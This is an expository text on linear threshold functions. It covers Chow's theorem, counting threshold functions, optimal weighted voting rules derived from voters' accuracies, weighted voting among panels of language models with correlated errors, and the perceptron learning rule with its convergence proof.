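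The rule f(x) = sgn(2x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 + x5) gives two voters weight 2 and three voters weight 1. Reversing all the votes reverses the outcome, so E[f(x)] = 0. The first voter is pivotal when 2x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 is +1 or -1. If x2 = +1, the last three votes must add up to -1 or -3, which has probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The probability is the same if x2 = -1, so the first voter has parameter 1/2, and so does the second by symmetry. The third voter is pivotal when the other four weighted votes cancel, which requires the first two voters to disagree and the last two to disagree. This has probability 1/4, and the same holds for the fourth and fifth voters. The Chow parameters are therefore 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

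In 1961 Chao-Kong Chow proved that no other Boolean function has the same Chow parameters as an LTF. A Boolean function is any rule that turns n yes/no inputs into a yes/no output, so an LTF's Chow parameters distinguish it even from rules that can't be written as weighted sums. Tannenbaum proved the theorem at about the same time, and the game theorist Lapidot later rediscovered it.

The proof, in O'Donnell's version, needs only one inequality. Write f with weights that leave no ties, let s(x) be the score, and let g be any Boolean function. For every input, f(x)s(x) = |s(x)|, because f(x) is the sign of s(x). Since g(x) is +1 or -1, g(x)s(x) is at most |s(x)|, with equality only where g(x) = f(x). So f maximises the average of the output times the score, and no other function reaches this maximum. The average, however, depends on f only through its Chow parameters:

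E[f(x)s(x)] = a0E[f(x)] + a1E[f(x)x1] + ... + anE[f(x)xn].

The same formula holds for g, so if f and g have the same Chow parameters, the two averages are equal. Then g also reaches the maximum and must equal f.

In the five-voter example, the maximum is 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 = 2.75, and the other 4,294,967,295 Boolean functions of five inputs all have lower averages. De and colleagues show that the argument also works if g can take any value between -1 and 1. Such a g can represent a rule that tosses coins, with g(x) as its average output, so a randomised rule cannot match an LTF's parameters either.

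The theorem does not extend to rules that are not LTFs. For example, "the two voters agree" and "the two voters disagree" both have Chow parameters 0, 0 and 0. If two different functions share their Chow parameters, neither is an LTF.

### From the parameters back to weights

By Chow's theorem, the parameters determine the rule, but the proof gives no way to find the weights. An obvious guess is to use the parameters as the threshold and weights. This works for the five-voter example, where the parameters are proportional to the weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and for the shareholders' ordinary motion, whose parameters are -1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

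Using the influences as weights fails for sgn(3x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5), in which the first voter prevails unless the other four all disagree. The first voter's influence is 7/8, and each of the others has influence 1/8. With these weights, the other four total only 4/8 and can never outvote the first, who becomes a dictator. The resulting rule is wrong on 2 of the 32 inputs, those where the other four all oppose the first.

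A designer may also ask for influences that no rule has. With three voters and non-negative weights, the influences can only be in the ratios 1:0:0, 1:1:0, 1:1:1 or 3:1:1, apart from the two rules that ignore the votes. So no choice of weights and quota gives influences in the ratio 3:2:1 or 2:1:1.

Even when a solution exists, finding it exactly is probably hard. Just checking a candidate involves computing E[f(x)], which means counting the coalitions that reach the quota. This problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of counting problems, and nobody expects one. In the 1960s, researchers published lookup tables for rules with up to eight inputs.

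De and colleagues give an exact method that takes 2^O(n) steps, far fewer than trying every LTF would take. It treats the output on each of the 2^n inputs as an unknown number between -1 and 1 and requires the n + 1 averages to match the given parameters. These conditions are linear, and by Chow's theorem only the outputs of f satisfy them, so a linear programme can find those outputs. A second linear programme then finds weights that produce them.

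For larger n, O'Donnell and Servedio give an algorithm that approximates an unknown LTF from its Chow parameters. Given an error rate e, it returns, with high probability, weights for a rule that disagrees with the original on at most a fraction e of the inputs. For fixed e, the running time grows only slightly faster than n². The given parameters may be slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on e but not on n.

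The algorithm uses the Chow parameters as weights for all but a few voters. O'Donnell and Servedio prove that every LTF is within error e of one with weights of this form, where the number of exceptions depends only on e. In the example with the heavy first voter, that voter is the only exception, and lowering the weight from 7/8 to 3/8 restores the rule. The algorithm tries many combinations of weights for the exceptional voters, estimates the Chow parameters of each resulting rule by sampling, and keeps a rule whose parameters are close to the target.

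This selection is safe only if rules with similar parameters give similar outputs. Chow's proof gives a first guarantee. Let d be the distance between the parameters of f and g, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If f has margin m, then f and g disagree on at most a fraction d/(2m) of the inputs. For a majority of 101 voters, m is about 0.1, so this fraction is at most about 5d. The bound is useless for rules with tiny margins, such as the rule that compares two long binary numbers.

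O'Donnell and Servedio avoid this problem by first changing f on a very small fraction of inputs so that few inputs have scores near zero. They conclude that the disagreement is at most about 1/√log(1/d), whatever n is. This bound shrinks very slowly as d falls, so the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in 1/e.

De and colleagues prove that the disagreement is at most 2^(-c(log(1/d))^(1/3)) for some constant c, which shrinks much faster. They also replace the search over weights with the repeated corrections that produce their small whole-number weights. The running time is about n² × (1/e)^O(log²(1/e)), and it is polynomial in both n and 1/e if the unknown rule has whole-number weights of polynomial size.

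These algorithms need little information about each vote, because estimating E[f(x)xi] takes only voter i's input and the outcome. O'Donnell and Servedio use this to solve the open problem of learning an LTF efficiently when each random example reveals its output but only one of its inputs.

### Counting the rules

With n voters there are 2^n possible combinations of votes, and therefore 2^(2^n) Boolean functions. For two voters, 14 of the 16 functions are LTFs, all except the "agree" and "disagree" rules. For three voters, we can count the LTFs by starting with those that have non-negative weights. Two of these ignore the votes, three are dictatorships, and six join two of the voters by AND or OR. Nine depend on all three voters: AND, OR, Maj_3, three rules of the form "this voter and at least one other", and three of the form "this voter or both of the others". Changing the sign of a voter's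 weight gives a new rule if the rule depends on that voter, so a rule that depends on k voters has 2^k versions. The total is 2 + 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 + 9 × 8 = 104 of the 256 functions.

For larger n, LTFs can be counted geometrically. Each weighting, made up of a threshold and weights (a0, a1, ..., an), is a point in a space with n + 1 dimensions. For each input, the weightings that give it a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane through the origin. The 2^n hyperplanes, one per input, cut the space into cones. No score changes sign inside a cone, so all its weightings give the same rule. Weightings in different cones give different rules, so the number of LTFs equals the number of cones.

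Ludwig Schläfli found an upper bound on the number of such cones in the nineteenth century. With C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from N, the bound is

2[C(2^n - 1, 0) + C(2^n - 1, 1) + ... + C(2^n - 1, n)].

For n = 2 the formula gives 14, which is exact. For n = 3 it gives 128, which is too high because the formula is for hyperplanes in general position, where at most three meet along any line. The corners of a cube include twelve sets of four that lie in one plane (the six faces and six diagonal rectangles). The four hyperplanes for each set meet along a line, which reduces the count by two cones, so the correct number is 128 - 24 = 104.

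*Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (Irmatov, 2020) gives the last term of the bound, 2C(2^n - 1, n), as an asymptotic formula for the number of threshold functions, meaning that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as n grows. The formula is roughly 2^(n² + 1)/n!, so the common estimate of 2^(n²) is right only to leading order in the exponent. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) lists the exact counts up to n = 9, which are far from the formula's values.

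| Inputs n | Number of LTFs | Share of all Boolean functions | 2C(2^n - 1, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 87.5% | 6 |
| 3 | 104 | 40.6% | 70 |
| 4 | 1,882 | 2.9% | 2,730 |
| 5 | 94,572 | 0.0022% | 339,822 |
| 9 | about 1.44 × 10^17 | about 1 in 10^137 | about 1.2 × 10^19 |

At n = 9 the formula is about 85 times too large. *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors* (Irmatov, 2024) helps to explain why. The formula follows if the hyperplane through n random corners of the cube almost never contains another corner. When it does, the extra corner usually forms a parallelogram with three of the n corners. The expected number of these parallelograms is about 3C(n, 3)(3/4)^n. This is about 19 at n = 9 and stays above one until n = 35, so nine inputs are far too few for the formula to be accurate.

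The 2020 paper also gives a relative error of about n²/2^n. This is hard to reconcile with coincidences whose probability shrinks only like (3/4)^n, which is a reason for caution about the proof. A cruder estimate by Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi, which Anthony quotes, does not depend on that proof. It puts the base-2 logarithm of the number of LTFs at n² - n log₂ n, up to an error proportional to n. At n = 9 this gives 52.5 before the error term, and the true value is 57.0.

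### The examples that pin a rule down

The cones also determine how many examples someone needs to identify a rule they already know is an LTF. Two cones that share a face lie on opposite sides of a single hyperplane, so their rules differ on exactly one input. Anthony calls an input essential to an LTF if flipping the output there gives another LTF, and proves that the essential inputs correspond one to one with the faces of the rule's cone.

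To identify a rule, one must know its output on every essential input, because otherwise a neighbouring rule remains possible. These outputs are also enough, because any weighting on the correct side of every face of the rule's cone lies inside the cone. The smallest number of examples that identifies a rule, its specification number, is therefore the number of faces of its cone.

With two voters, three examples are enough to identify AND among LTFs. The motion passes if both vote yes, fails if only the first does, and fails if only the second does. The fourth input, two no votes, is not essential, because flipping its output would give the "agree" rule, which is not an LTF. Identifying the dictatorship of the first voter takes all four examples.

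Five of the 16 possible inputs to the shareholders' ordinary motion are essential. The motion passes with the votes of Ada and Ben, of Ada and Cleo, or of Ben, Cleo and Dov, and it fails with only Ada and Dov or only Ben and Cleo. These same five facts determined the smallest whole-number weights, 3, 2, 2 and 1.

Five is the smallest possible specification number for an LTF with four voters. A cone in n + 1 dimensions that contains no whole line has at least n + 1 faces, so every LTF has a specification number of at least n + 1. Decision lists that depend on all their inputs reach this minimum. The foundation's procedure for grant applications is such a list, and four of its eight cases are enough to identify it. In 1995 Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor conjectured that no other LTFs reach the minimum. Lozin and colleagues disproved this with a family of rules whose smallest member is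 the shareholders' ordinary motion, which is not a decision list because no shareholder can decide the outcome alone.

At the other extreme, the rule that always says yes needs all 2^n examples, because changing any single output leaves an LTF. Such rules are rare enough that the average number of examples needed, taken over all LTFs, stays small. Anthony proves that this average lies between n + 1 and 2n, using a theorem of Fukuda, Tamura and Tokuyama on the average number of faces of cones like these. For n = 2, the other planes cut each of the four planes into six pieces, and each piece is a face of two cones. The 14 cones therefore have 48 faces in total, an average of 3.43 each. At n = 9 the average is 13.9 examples out of 512 possible inputs. Anthony leaves open whether the ratio of the average to n + 1 approaches a limit.

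These examples identify a rule only among LTFs, whereas its Chow parameters identify it among all Boolean functions. Each Boolean function of n inputs can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its n + 1 Chow parameters. The LTFs are exactly the corners of the smallest convex body that contains all these points. Chow's proof shows that an LTF's point lies further in the direction of its weights than any other function's point, so it must be a corner.

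Anthony shows that an edge joins two corners exactly when their rules differ on a single combination of inputs, so the number of edges at a corner is the rule's specification number. For two inputs, the body is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with 12 diamond-shaped faces and 14 corners. Three edges meet at each of the eight corners for AND, OR and their variants with reversed inputs. Four edges meet at each of the other six corners, which belong to the two constant rules, the two dictatorships and their opposites. The "agree" and "disagree" rules both lie at the centre.

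## When a weighted sum is the best rule: independent votes

Voters often want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. For example, engineers judging whether a bridge is safe all want the correct answer, so the best voting rule for them is the one that gives it most often. If the voters judge independently, that rule is an LTF whose weights depend only on how often each voter is right.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved this for questions where yes and no are equally likely in advance. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, published the same theorem, which Shapley had proved in 1979. They then learned that it was already known outside the study of voting. The earliest source they cite for it is Pierce's 1961 thesis on building reliable digital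 systems from redundant parts.

### From Bayes' rule to weights

Let T be the true answer, +1 for yes and -1 for no. Before anyone votes, the probability that the answer is yes is p₀. Voter i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is true. Independence means that, given T, one voter's mistake does not change the probability that another voter is mistaken.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer after the votes x = (x1, ..., xn):

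P(T = +1 | x) = p0 P(x | T = +1) / P(x),

P(T = -1 | x) = (1 - p0) P(x | T = -1) / P(x).

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x) and leaves the odds of yes:

odds = p0/(1 - p0) × P(x | T = +1) / P(x | T = -1).

Because the votes are independent, the last ratio is a product with one factor per voter. A yes vote from voter i has probability pi if yes is true and 1 - pi if no is true, so its factor is pi/(1 - pi). A no vote has the inverse factor, (1 - pi)/pi. The logarithm of voter i's factor is therefore log(pi/(1 - pi)) for a yes and minus the same number for a no, which is xi log(pi/(1 - pi)). Adding up the logarithms gives

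log odds = a0 + a1x1 + ... + anxn, with a0 = log(p0/(1 - p0)) and ai = log(pi/(1 - pi)).

Yes is the more probable answer when the odds exceed 1, which is when this sum is positive. A rule's accuracy is the probability that its answer is true, averaged over all combinations of votes. Accuracy is therefore highest when the rule picks the more probable answer for every combination, which is what sgn(a0 + a1x1 + ... + anxn) does. If the sum is zero, both answers are equally probable, so either choice is equally good.

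Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the weights and the threshold together. With natural logarithms, which this section uses from here on, a voter who is right 60% of the time has weight 0.41. At 70% the weight is 0.85, at 90% it is 2.20 and at 99% it is 4.60. A voter who is right half the time has weight 0. One who is right less often has a negative weight, so their vote for an answer counts against it. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) uses negative weights to protect a panel of AI models from a member that persistently argues for wrong answers. The panel can then become more accurate than it was without that member.

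The result also holds when a voter is better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose an inspector approves 90% of safe bridges but also 40% of unsafe ones. A yes vote multiplies the odds that a bridge is safe by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and a no vote multiplies them by 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The logarithms of these factors are 0.81 and -1.79. Both are given by -0.49 + 1.30x, where x is +1 for a yes vote and -1 for a no vote. The inspector therefore gets a weight of 1.30, and -0.49 goes into the threshold. The same calculation turns any set of independent yes/no votes into an LTF.

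### One good voter and three weaker ones

Suppose one voter is right 70% of the time and three others are each right 60% of the time, with yes and no equally likely in advance. The weights are 0.85, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41, and the threshold is 0. Two of the weaker voters have a combined weight of 0.81, and all three have 1.22, so the first voter's choice wins unless all three others disagree. The whole-number weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 give the same rule.

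The rule is right in two cases:

- The first voter is right and the other three are not all wrong, which has probability 0.7 × (1 - 0.4³) = 0.6552.
- The first voter is wrong and the other three are all right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.0648.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of the three weaker voters | 64.8% |
| Simple majority of all four, coin toss for ties | 68.4% |
| First voter alone | 70.0% |
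| Log-odds weights | 72.0% |

Simple majority does worse than the first voter alone because it gives the weaker voters too much weight. It differs from the best rule only in ties, which happen in 33% of cases. If the first voter breaks the ties, simple majority becomes the best rule.

Suppose now that yes is true in only 20% of such cases. The threshold becomes log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39. Four yes votes score 0.68, but yes votes from the first voter and two others score -0.13, so the best rule now answers yes only when all four voters do. It is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 80% for always answering no. Similarly, if a wrong yes is c times as harmful as a wrong no, the best rule subtracts log c from the threshold and keeps the same weights. Shapley and Grofman mention constitutional amendments as a case where a group may want such a special majority.

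In the best rule, each voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy, but the voter's influence depends on everyone's. Three voters with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70% have weights 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the third decides alone because its weight exceeds the other two combined. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, its weight rises to 0.62. Any two voters then outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule is a simple majority. That rule is right 71.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the best voter alone. The weights change smoothly with the accuracies, but the rule changes abruptly because only a few rules are possible with three voters.

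The benefit of weighting votes depends on how much the voters' accuracies differ. If all voters are equally accurate, simple majority is already the best rule. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares upper bounds on the error of simple majority and of voting with log-odds weights, for K independent voters whose accuracies are close to one half. Each bound has the form exp(-E), and log-odds weights increase E by about 2K times the variance of the accuracies.

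### When the votes are not independent

Suppose two voters always agree when the true answer is yes and always disagree when it is no. In each case, the two possible pairs of votes are equally likely. Each voter alone is right half the time, so each has log-odds weight 0. But the best rule, which is to answer yes if they agree and no if they disagree, is always right.

This is the agreement rule, which is not an LTF. With yes and no equally likely, each of the four combinations of votes has probability 1/4. An LTF must get at least one of them wrong, so it can be right at most 75% of the time. AND reaches 75% because it is wrong only when both vote no.

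Shapley and Grofman give a less artificial example with three voters. An opponent can deceive one of them, nobody knows which, and that voter is always wrong. The other two are independently right 90% of the time. A unanimous vote must be wrong because it includes the deceived voter, so the best rule follows a two-to-one majority and reverses a unanimous vote. It is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for simple majority. No weighted sum can represent this rule either. If exchanging voters does not change the probabilities, and errors are equally likely under both answers, simple majority is best if and only if, for every k above half the group, it is at least as likely that exactly k voters are right as that exactly k are wrong.

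When votes depend on each other less strongly, the best rule can still be a weighted sum, but with different weights. Suppose that in the example with four voters, the second and third each take their opinion from the same newspaper report.

If the second and third voters both repeat a report that is right 60% of the time, they amount to one voter. The pair should share a weight of 0.41, and the fourth voter has another 0.41. These add up to 0.81 before rounding, which is less than 0.85, so the first voter should decide alone, with an accuracy of 70%. The original weights count the report twice and give an accuracy of 69.6%. In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) prove more generally that voters who only follow others should get no weight and that the independent voters should keep the weights they had.

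Now suppose the report is right two thirds of the time and each of the two voters independently misreads it 20% of the time. Each is still right 60% of the time, but both are right with probability 0.44 and both are wrong with probability 0.24. If they agree, the log odds change by log(0.44/0.24) = 0.61, and if they disagree, their votes cancel. Each should have a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.41. The rule still makes the same decisions as for independent voters, but its accuracy falls from 72% to 71.2%.

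When larger groups of voters share a source, the best rule may not be a weighted sum. Suppose nine voters form three groups of three. Each group has its own source, which is right 70% of the time, and each member misreads it 10% of the time. A unanimous group shifts the log odds by 0.84, and a group split two to one shifts them by 0.66. The third vote adds little because two matching votes already show fairly reliably what the source reported. Two split groups (1.33) outweigh a unanimous one (0.84), so the best rule takes the majority in each group and then the majority of the three results. It is right 77.0% of the time, against 76.2% for a simple majority of all nine. As Shapley and Grofman note, no set of weights represents a majority of majorities. Four yes votes win if two groups have two each, but five lose if they are divided three, one and one.

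Dependence between votes can help or harm the group's accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) prove that it never helps when it arises only from voters basing their votes on others' views. Any rule applied to the resulting votes is also a rule applied to the original views, so it cannot beat the best rule for those views. They use this to argue for secret ballots, provided the group uses the right weights. Under simple majority, copying can help. Three voters with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70% are right 67.3% of the time if they vote independently, and 70% if the first two copy the third. The theorem does not cover the pair whose agreement reveals the answer, because their votes depend jointly on the truth and not on each other's views.

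### A guarantee under any probabilities

Using the log-odds rule requires knowing how accurate the voters are. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, a discussion paper from Hitotsubashi University, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) assume nothing about the probabilities and do not require the question to have a correct answer. They require only that the voting rule avoid an outcome every voter would regret, in which nobody agrees with the group's decisions more than half the time.

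They call a rule f robust if, for every probability distribution over the 2^n combinations of votes, at least one voter agrees with the outcome with probability strictly greater than 1/2. They prove that f is robust if and only if it can be written as

f(x) = sgn(a1x1 + ... + anxn)

with non-negative weights, no threshold, and a weighted sum that is never zero. If the guarantee is weakened to "at least 1/2", ties are allowed, and any way of breaking them will do.

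One direction takes a few lines. For such a rule, f(x)(a1x1 + ... + anxn) is positive for every x, so its average under any distribution is positive:

a1E[f(x)x1] + ... + anE[f(x)xn] > 0.

At least one of the averages E[f(x)xi] must then be positive, which means that voter i agrees with the outcome more than half the time. (If all combinations are equally likely, these averages are Chow parameters.)

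For the other direction, Nakada and colleagues draw up a table with a row for each voter and a column for each combination of votes. Each entry is +1 if the voter agrees with the outcome and -1 otherwise. By a 1944 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, either some non-negative row weights make every weighted column total positive, or some probability distribution over the columns gives no row a positive average, but not both. In the first case, the row weights serve as weights for the rule. In the second, no voter agrees with the outcome more than half the time under that distribution.

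Under the majority of majorities, all nine voters can disagree with the outcome more often than not. Suppose two of the three groups are chosen at random, and two random members of each vote yes while the other five voters vote no. The motion always passes, but each voter votes yes only 4/9 of the time.

Some LTFs fail too, because the theorem excludes thresholds that matter. Suppose a motion needs two-thirds of the votes to pass, and a large number of voters each say yes with probability 60%, independently. Nearly every motion fails, so each voter agrees with the outcome only about 40% of the time. Among rules that treat all voters alike, only simple majority with an odd number of voters is robust. No such rule is robust with an even number, but giving the chair a casting vote restores the guarantee.

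*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* shows another property that only weighted majority rules have. If every voter leans towards the true answer and each vote is only weakly correlated with the outcome, a large group using a weighted majority almost certainly decides correctly, whatever the probability distribution. The weak correlation is essential, because if all voters repeat one signal that is right 60% of the time, a group of any size is right 60% of the time.

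### Weighted votes among AI models

Developers often put a question to several language models and take the most common answer. With K possible answers, the log-odds weight of a model that is right with probability p becomes log((K - 1)p/(1 - p)), and the answer with the largest total weight wins. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is the best rule if the models' errors are independent and, after a random shuffle of the options, all wrong answers are equally likely. With four options, a model that is right 30% of the time gets a positive weight, because guessing would be right 25% of the time.

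Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested such votes with nine small models on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice on science, law and everyday situations, and the rest arithmetic. They estimated each model's accuracy on half of the questions and tested the rules on the other half, over ten splits. Log-odds weights raised accuracy by ten points over an unweighted vote, but the weighted vote was still less accurate than the best single model.

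Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine larger models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the most common answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, without the logarithm, and this weighting added 0.2 points.

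| Test | Best single model | Unweighted vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozza and colleagues, nine small models | 75.0% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| Kohli, nine larger models | 71.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Ai and colleagues, four models on exam questions | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% |

The theory for independent voters partly explains the contrast between the first two rows, since weights help such voters only if their accuracies differ. On multiple-choice questions, one of the small models was right 38% of the time and another 77%. Kohli's models were all between 64% and 72% accurate, so any sensible weights would have been nearly equal.

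Correlated errors help explain why two of the three weighted votes fell short of the best single model and the third was barely ahead of it. Kohli simulated the same nine models with independent errors, allowing for some questions being harder than others, and found that an unweighted vote would have been right about 94% of the time instead of 72%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine such votes carry as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The simulation sorted questions into only three levels of difficulty, so some of the gap between 94% and 72% may reflect questions that are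 hard for everyone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a panel of 15 models. An unweighted vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, however, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers. Rozza and colleagues found that two wrong models gave the same wrong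 answer more often than independence would predict, by 10.3 percentage points for models with a common lineage and 11.6 for the others.

Rozza and colleagues sampled eight answers from each model and split the model's vote among them in proportion to how often each appeared. They estimated the models' accuracies from how the models agreed with one another, without using any correct answers. The resulting weighted sum was right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points above the best single model. Most of that gain came from the arithmetic problems, on which the best model overall was weak and another was strong.

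Attempts to model the correlation have had mixed results. Rozza and colleagues modeled a hidden "lure", a wrong answer that could attract several models at once, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Kohli's weights, which take the measured correlations into account, closed about a fifth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent votes on one task, but did worse than an unweighted vote on another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and found that dependence can change how many yes votes a panel should require when a wrong yes and a wrong no are not equally bad.

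## The perceptron: learning the weights from examples

The log-odds formula requires knowing how accurate each voter is. Often nobody knows this, but there are past cases with known answers. A bank, for instance, has records of old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The perceptron needs only such examples. It takes them one at a time and changes the weights whenever the weighted sum gives a wrong answer.

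### From a fixed neuron to a learning machine

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a nerve cell as a threshold rule. Other neurons act on the cell through contacts called synapses, some excitatory and some inhibitory. The cell fires when at least a fixed number θ of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same time and no inhibitory synapse is active.

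This rule is an LTF. If the cell has p excitatory synapses, each gets weight 1 and each inhibitory synapse gets weight -p. The cell fires when the total weight of its active synapses is at least θ. One active inhibitory synapse brings the total down to at most p - p = 0, which prevents the cell from firing. McCulloch and Pitts also considered a milder inhibition, in which each active inhibitory synapse raises the required number of active excitatory synapses by one, equivalent to a weight of -1. They proved that networks with either kind of inhibition can do the same things, though not always equally fast.

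McCulloch and Pitts's networks can't learn, because the model assumes that the connections never change. They knew that learning alters real nervous systems, but they argued that every network that changes has an equivalent network with fixed connections. Their theory shows which behaviour a network can have, but not how a network could acquire it from experience.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt made the weights adjustable. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network with three kinds of units. Sensory units respond to light. Association units each add up the signals from randomly chosen sensory units and fire if the total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units and give the answer. Each association unit has a "value" that determines the strength of its signal and can change with experience. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt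 (1962) called the neuron model a direct descendant of McCulloch and Pitts's, and the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

Rosenblatt's group also built a perceptron. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with a camera of 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units and 8 response units. The weights were voltages, and small electric motors adjusted them by turning potentiometers. The operator showed the machine a picture and flipped a switch next to each response light that was wrong. A voltage then drove the motors of the association units that had contributed to the wrong answer. The operator checked every few seconds whether the answer had changed.

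Besides a threshold unit with adjustable weights, the Mark I had a layer of feature detectors, the association units, whose wiring stayed the same during training. This layer affects which rules the machine can represent. For example, no weights on two votes give the rule "the two voters agree", but the rule becomes an OR if one detector fires when both voters say yes and another fires when both say no. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible picture can represent any division of the pictures into two classes. That would take 2^400 units for the Mark I's grid, and Rosenblatt called the construction clearly uneconomical.

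With fewer detectors, a response unit cannot produce most classifications. Rosenblatt quotes a theorem by Joseph and Hay that uses the same count as Schläfli's bound on the number of cones. By this theorem, a response unit with 512 adjustable weights can produce at most half of the possible divisions of 1,024 pictures into two classes, and fewer than one in a million for 1,200 pictures.

Today "perceptron" usually means only the last stage, a single threshold unit that applies adjustable weights directly to the inputs. A perceptron in this sense is an LTF. The word can also mean the procedure for learning the weights, and a "multilayer perceptron" is a network with several layers of adjustable weights.

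### Correcting mistakes

The Mark I manual describes two ways to teach the machine a classification. In forced learning, the operator sets the desired response for each picture and the machine strengthens that response, even if it would have given it anyway. In error correction, the weights change only after a wrong response. Hay and colleagues report that error correction generally gives better results, and this method became the perceptron learning rule.

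For an LTF, the rule works as follows. An extra input x0, which is always +1, turns the threshold a0 into an ordinary weight. All weights start at 0. For an example with inputs x and correct answer y, the learner calculates

sgn(a0x0 + a1x1 + ... + anxn).

If the result equals y, the weights stay the same. If not, the learner adds y × xi to each weight ai, including a0. This changes the score on that example by y(x0² + ... + xn²) = y(n + 1), which is always in the right direction but not always enough to correct the answer.

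The table shows the rule learning AND on two inputs. The learner cycles through the four possible inputs in the same order.

| Step | x1, x2 | Correct answer | Score | Output | a0, a1, a2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | +1 | 0 | +1, right | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | +1, -1 | -1 | 0 | +1, wrong | -1, -1, 1 |
| 3 | -1, +1 | -1 | 1 | +1, wrong | -2, 0, 0 |
| 4 | -1, -1 | -1 | -2 | -1, right | -2, 0, 0 |
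| 5 | +1, +1 | +1 | -2 | -1, wrong | -1, 1, 1 |
| 6 | +1, -1 | -1 | -1 | -1, right | -1, 1, 1 |
| 7 | -1, +1 | -1 | -1 | -1, right | -1, 1, 1 |
| 8 | -1, -1 | -1 | -3 | -1, right | -1, 1, 1 |

In step 9 the first input scores 1, which is correct, so the weights no longer change. After three corrections the rule is sgn(-1 + x1 + x2). The number of corrections depends on the order of the examples. If the input with two no votes comes first, a single correction gives the same weights.

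### Why the corrections stop

Suppose some weights fit all the examples. We scale them, together with the threshold, to length 1 and call the result u = (u0, u1, ..., un). Let g be the smallest absolute score that u gives to any example, and let R be the length of the longest input vector, including the constant coordinate. By the convergence theorem, a perceptron that starts from zero weights makes at most R²/g² mistakes, regardless of the number of examples or their order.

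Let a be the current weight vector, and write a·x for the score a0x0 + ... + anxn and a·u for a0u0 + ... + anun. In the proof, we track two quantities through the corrections.

- The sum a·u increases by y(x·u) at each correction. Since u gives the right answer on every example, y(x·u) is the absolute score under u, which is at least g. After k mistakes, a·u is therefore at least kg.
- The squared length of a changes by 2y(a·x) + |x|² at each correction. The learner corrects only after a wrong answer, so y(a·x) is zero or negative, and the squared length increases by at most R². After k mistakes, the length of a is therefore at most R√k.

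Since u has length 1, a·u can't exceed the length of a. So kg ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ R²/g².

With inputs of +1 and -1, R² = n + 1. For Maj_3, the best margin is 1/√3, so the learner makes at most 4 × 3 = 12 mistakes. If it cycles through the eight inputs from most yes votes to fewest, it makes six mistakes and ends with threshold 0 and weights 2, 2 and 2. For a majority of 101 voters, the bound is 102 × 101 = 10,302 mistakes, although there are 2^101 possible inputs.

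Rosenblatt called the theorem fundamental to the theory of perceptrons. It holds for any starting weights and any sequence in which every example keeps coming back. Rosenblatt admitted that the first published proof was not rigorous and credited later versions to Block, Joseph, Kesten and others. The bound in the book includes the number of different stimuli as a factor, and Rosenblatt considered it a poor estimate of the actual number of steps. The short proof above is usually credited to Albert Novikoff, who published it in 1962.

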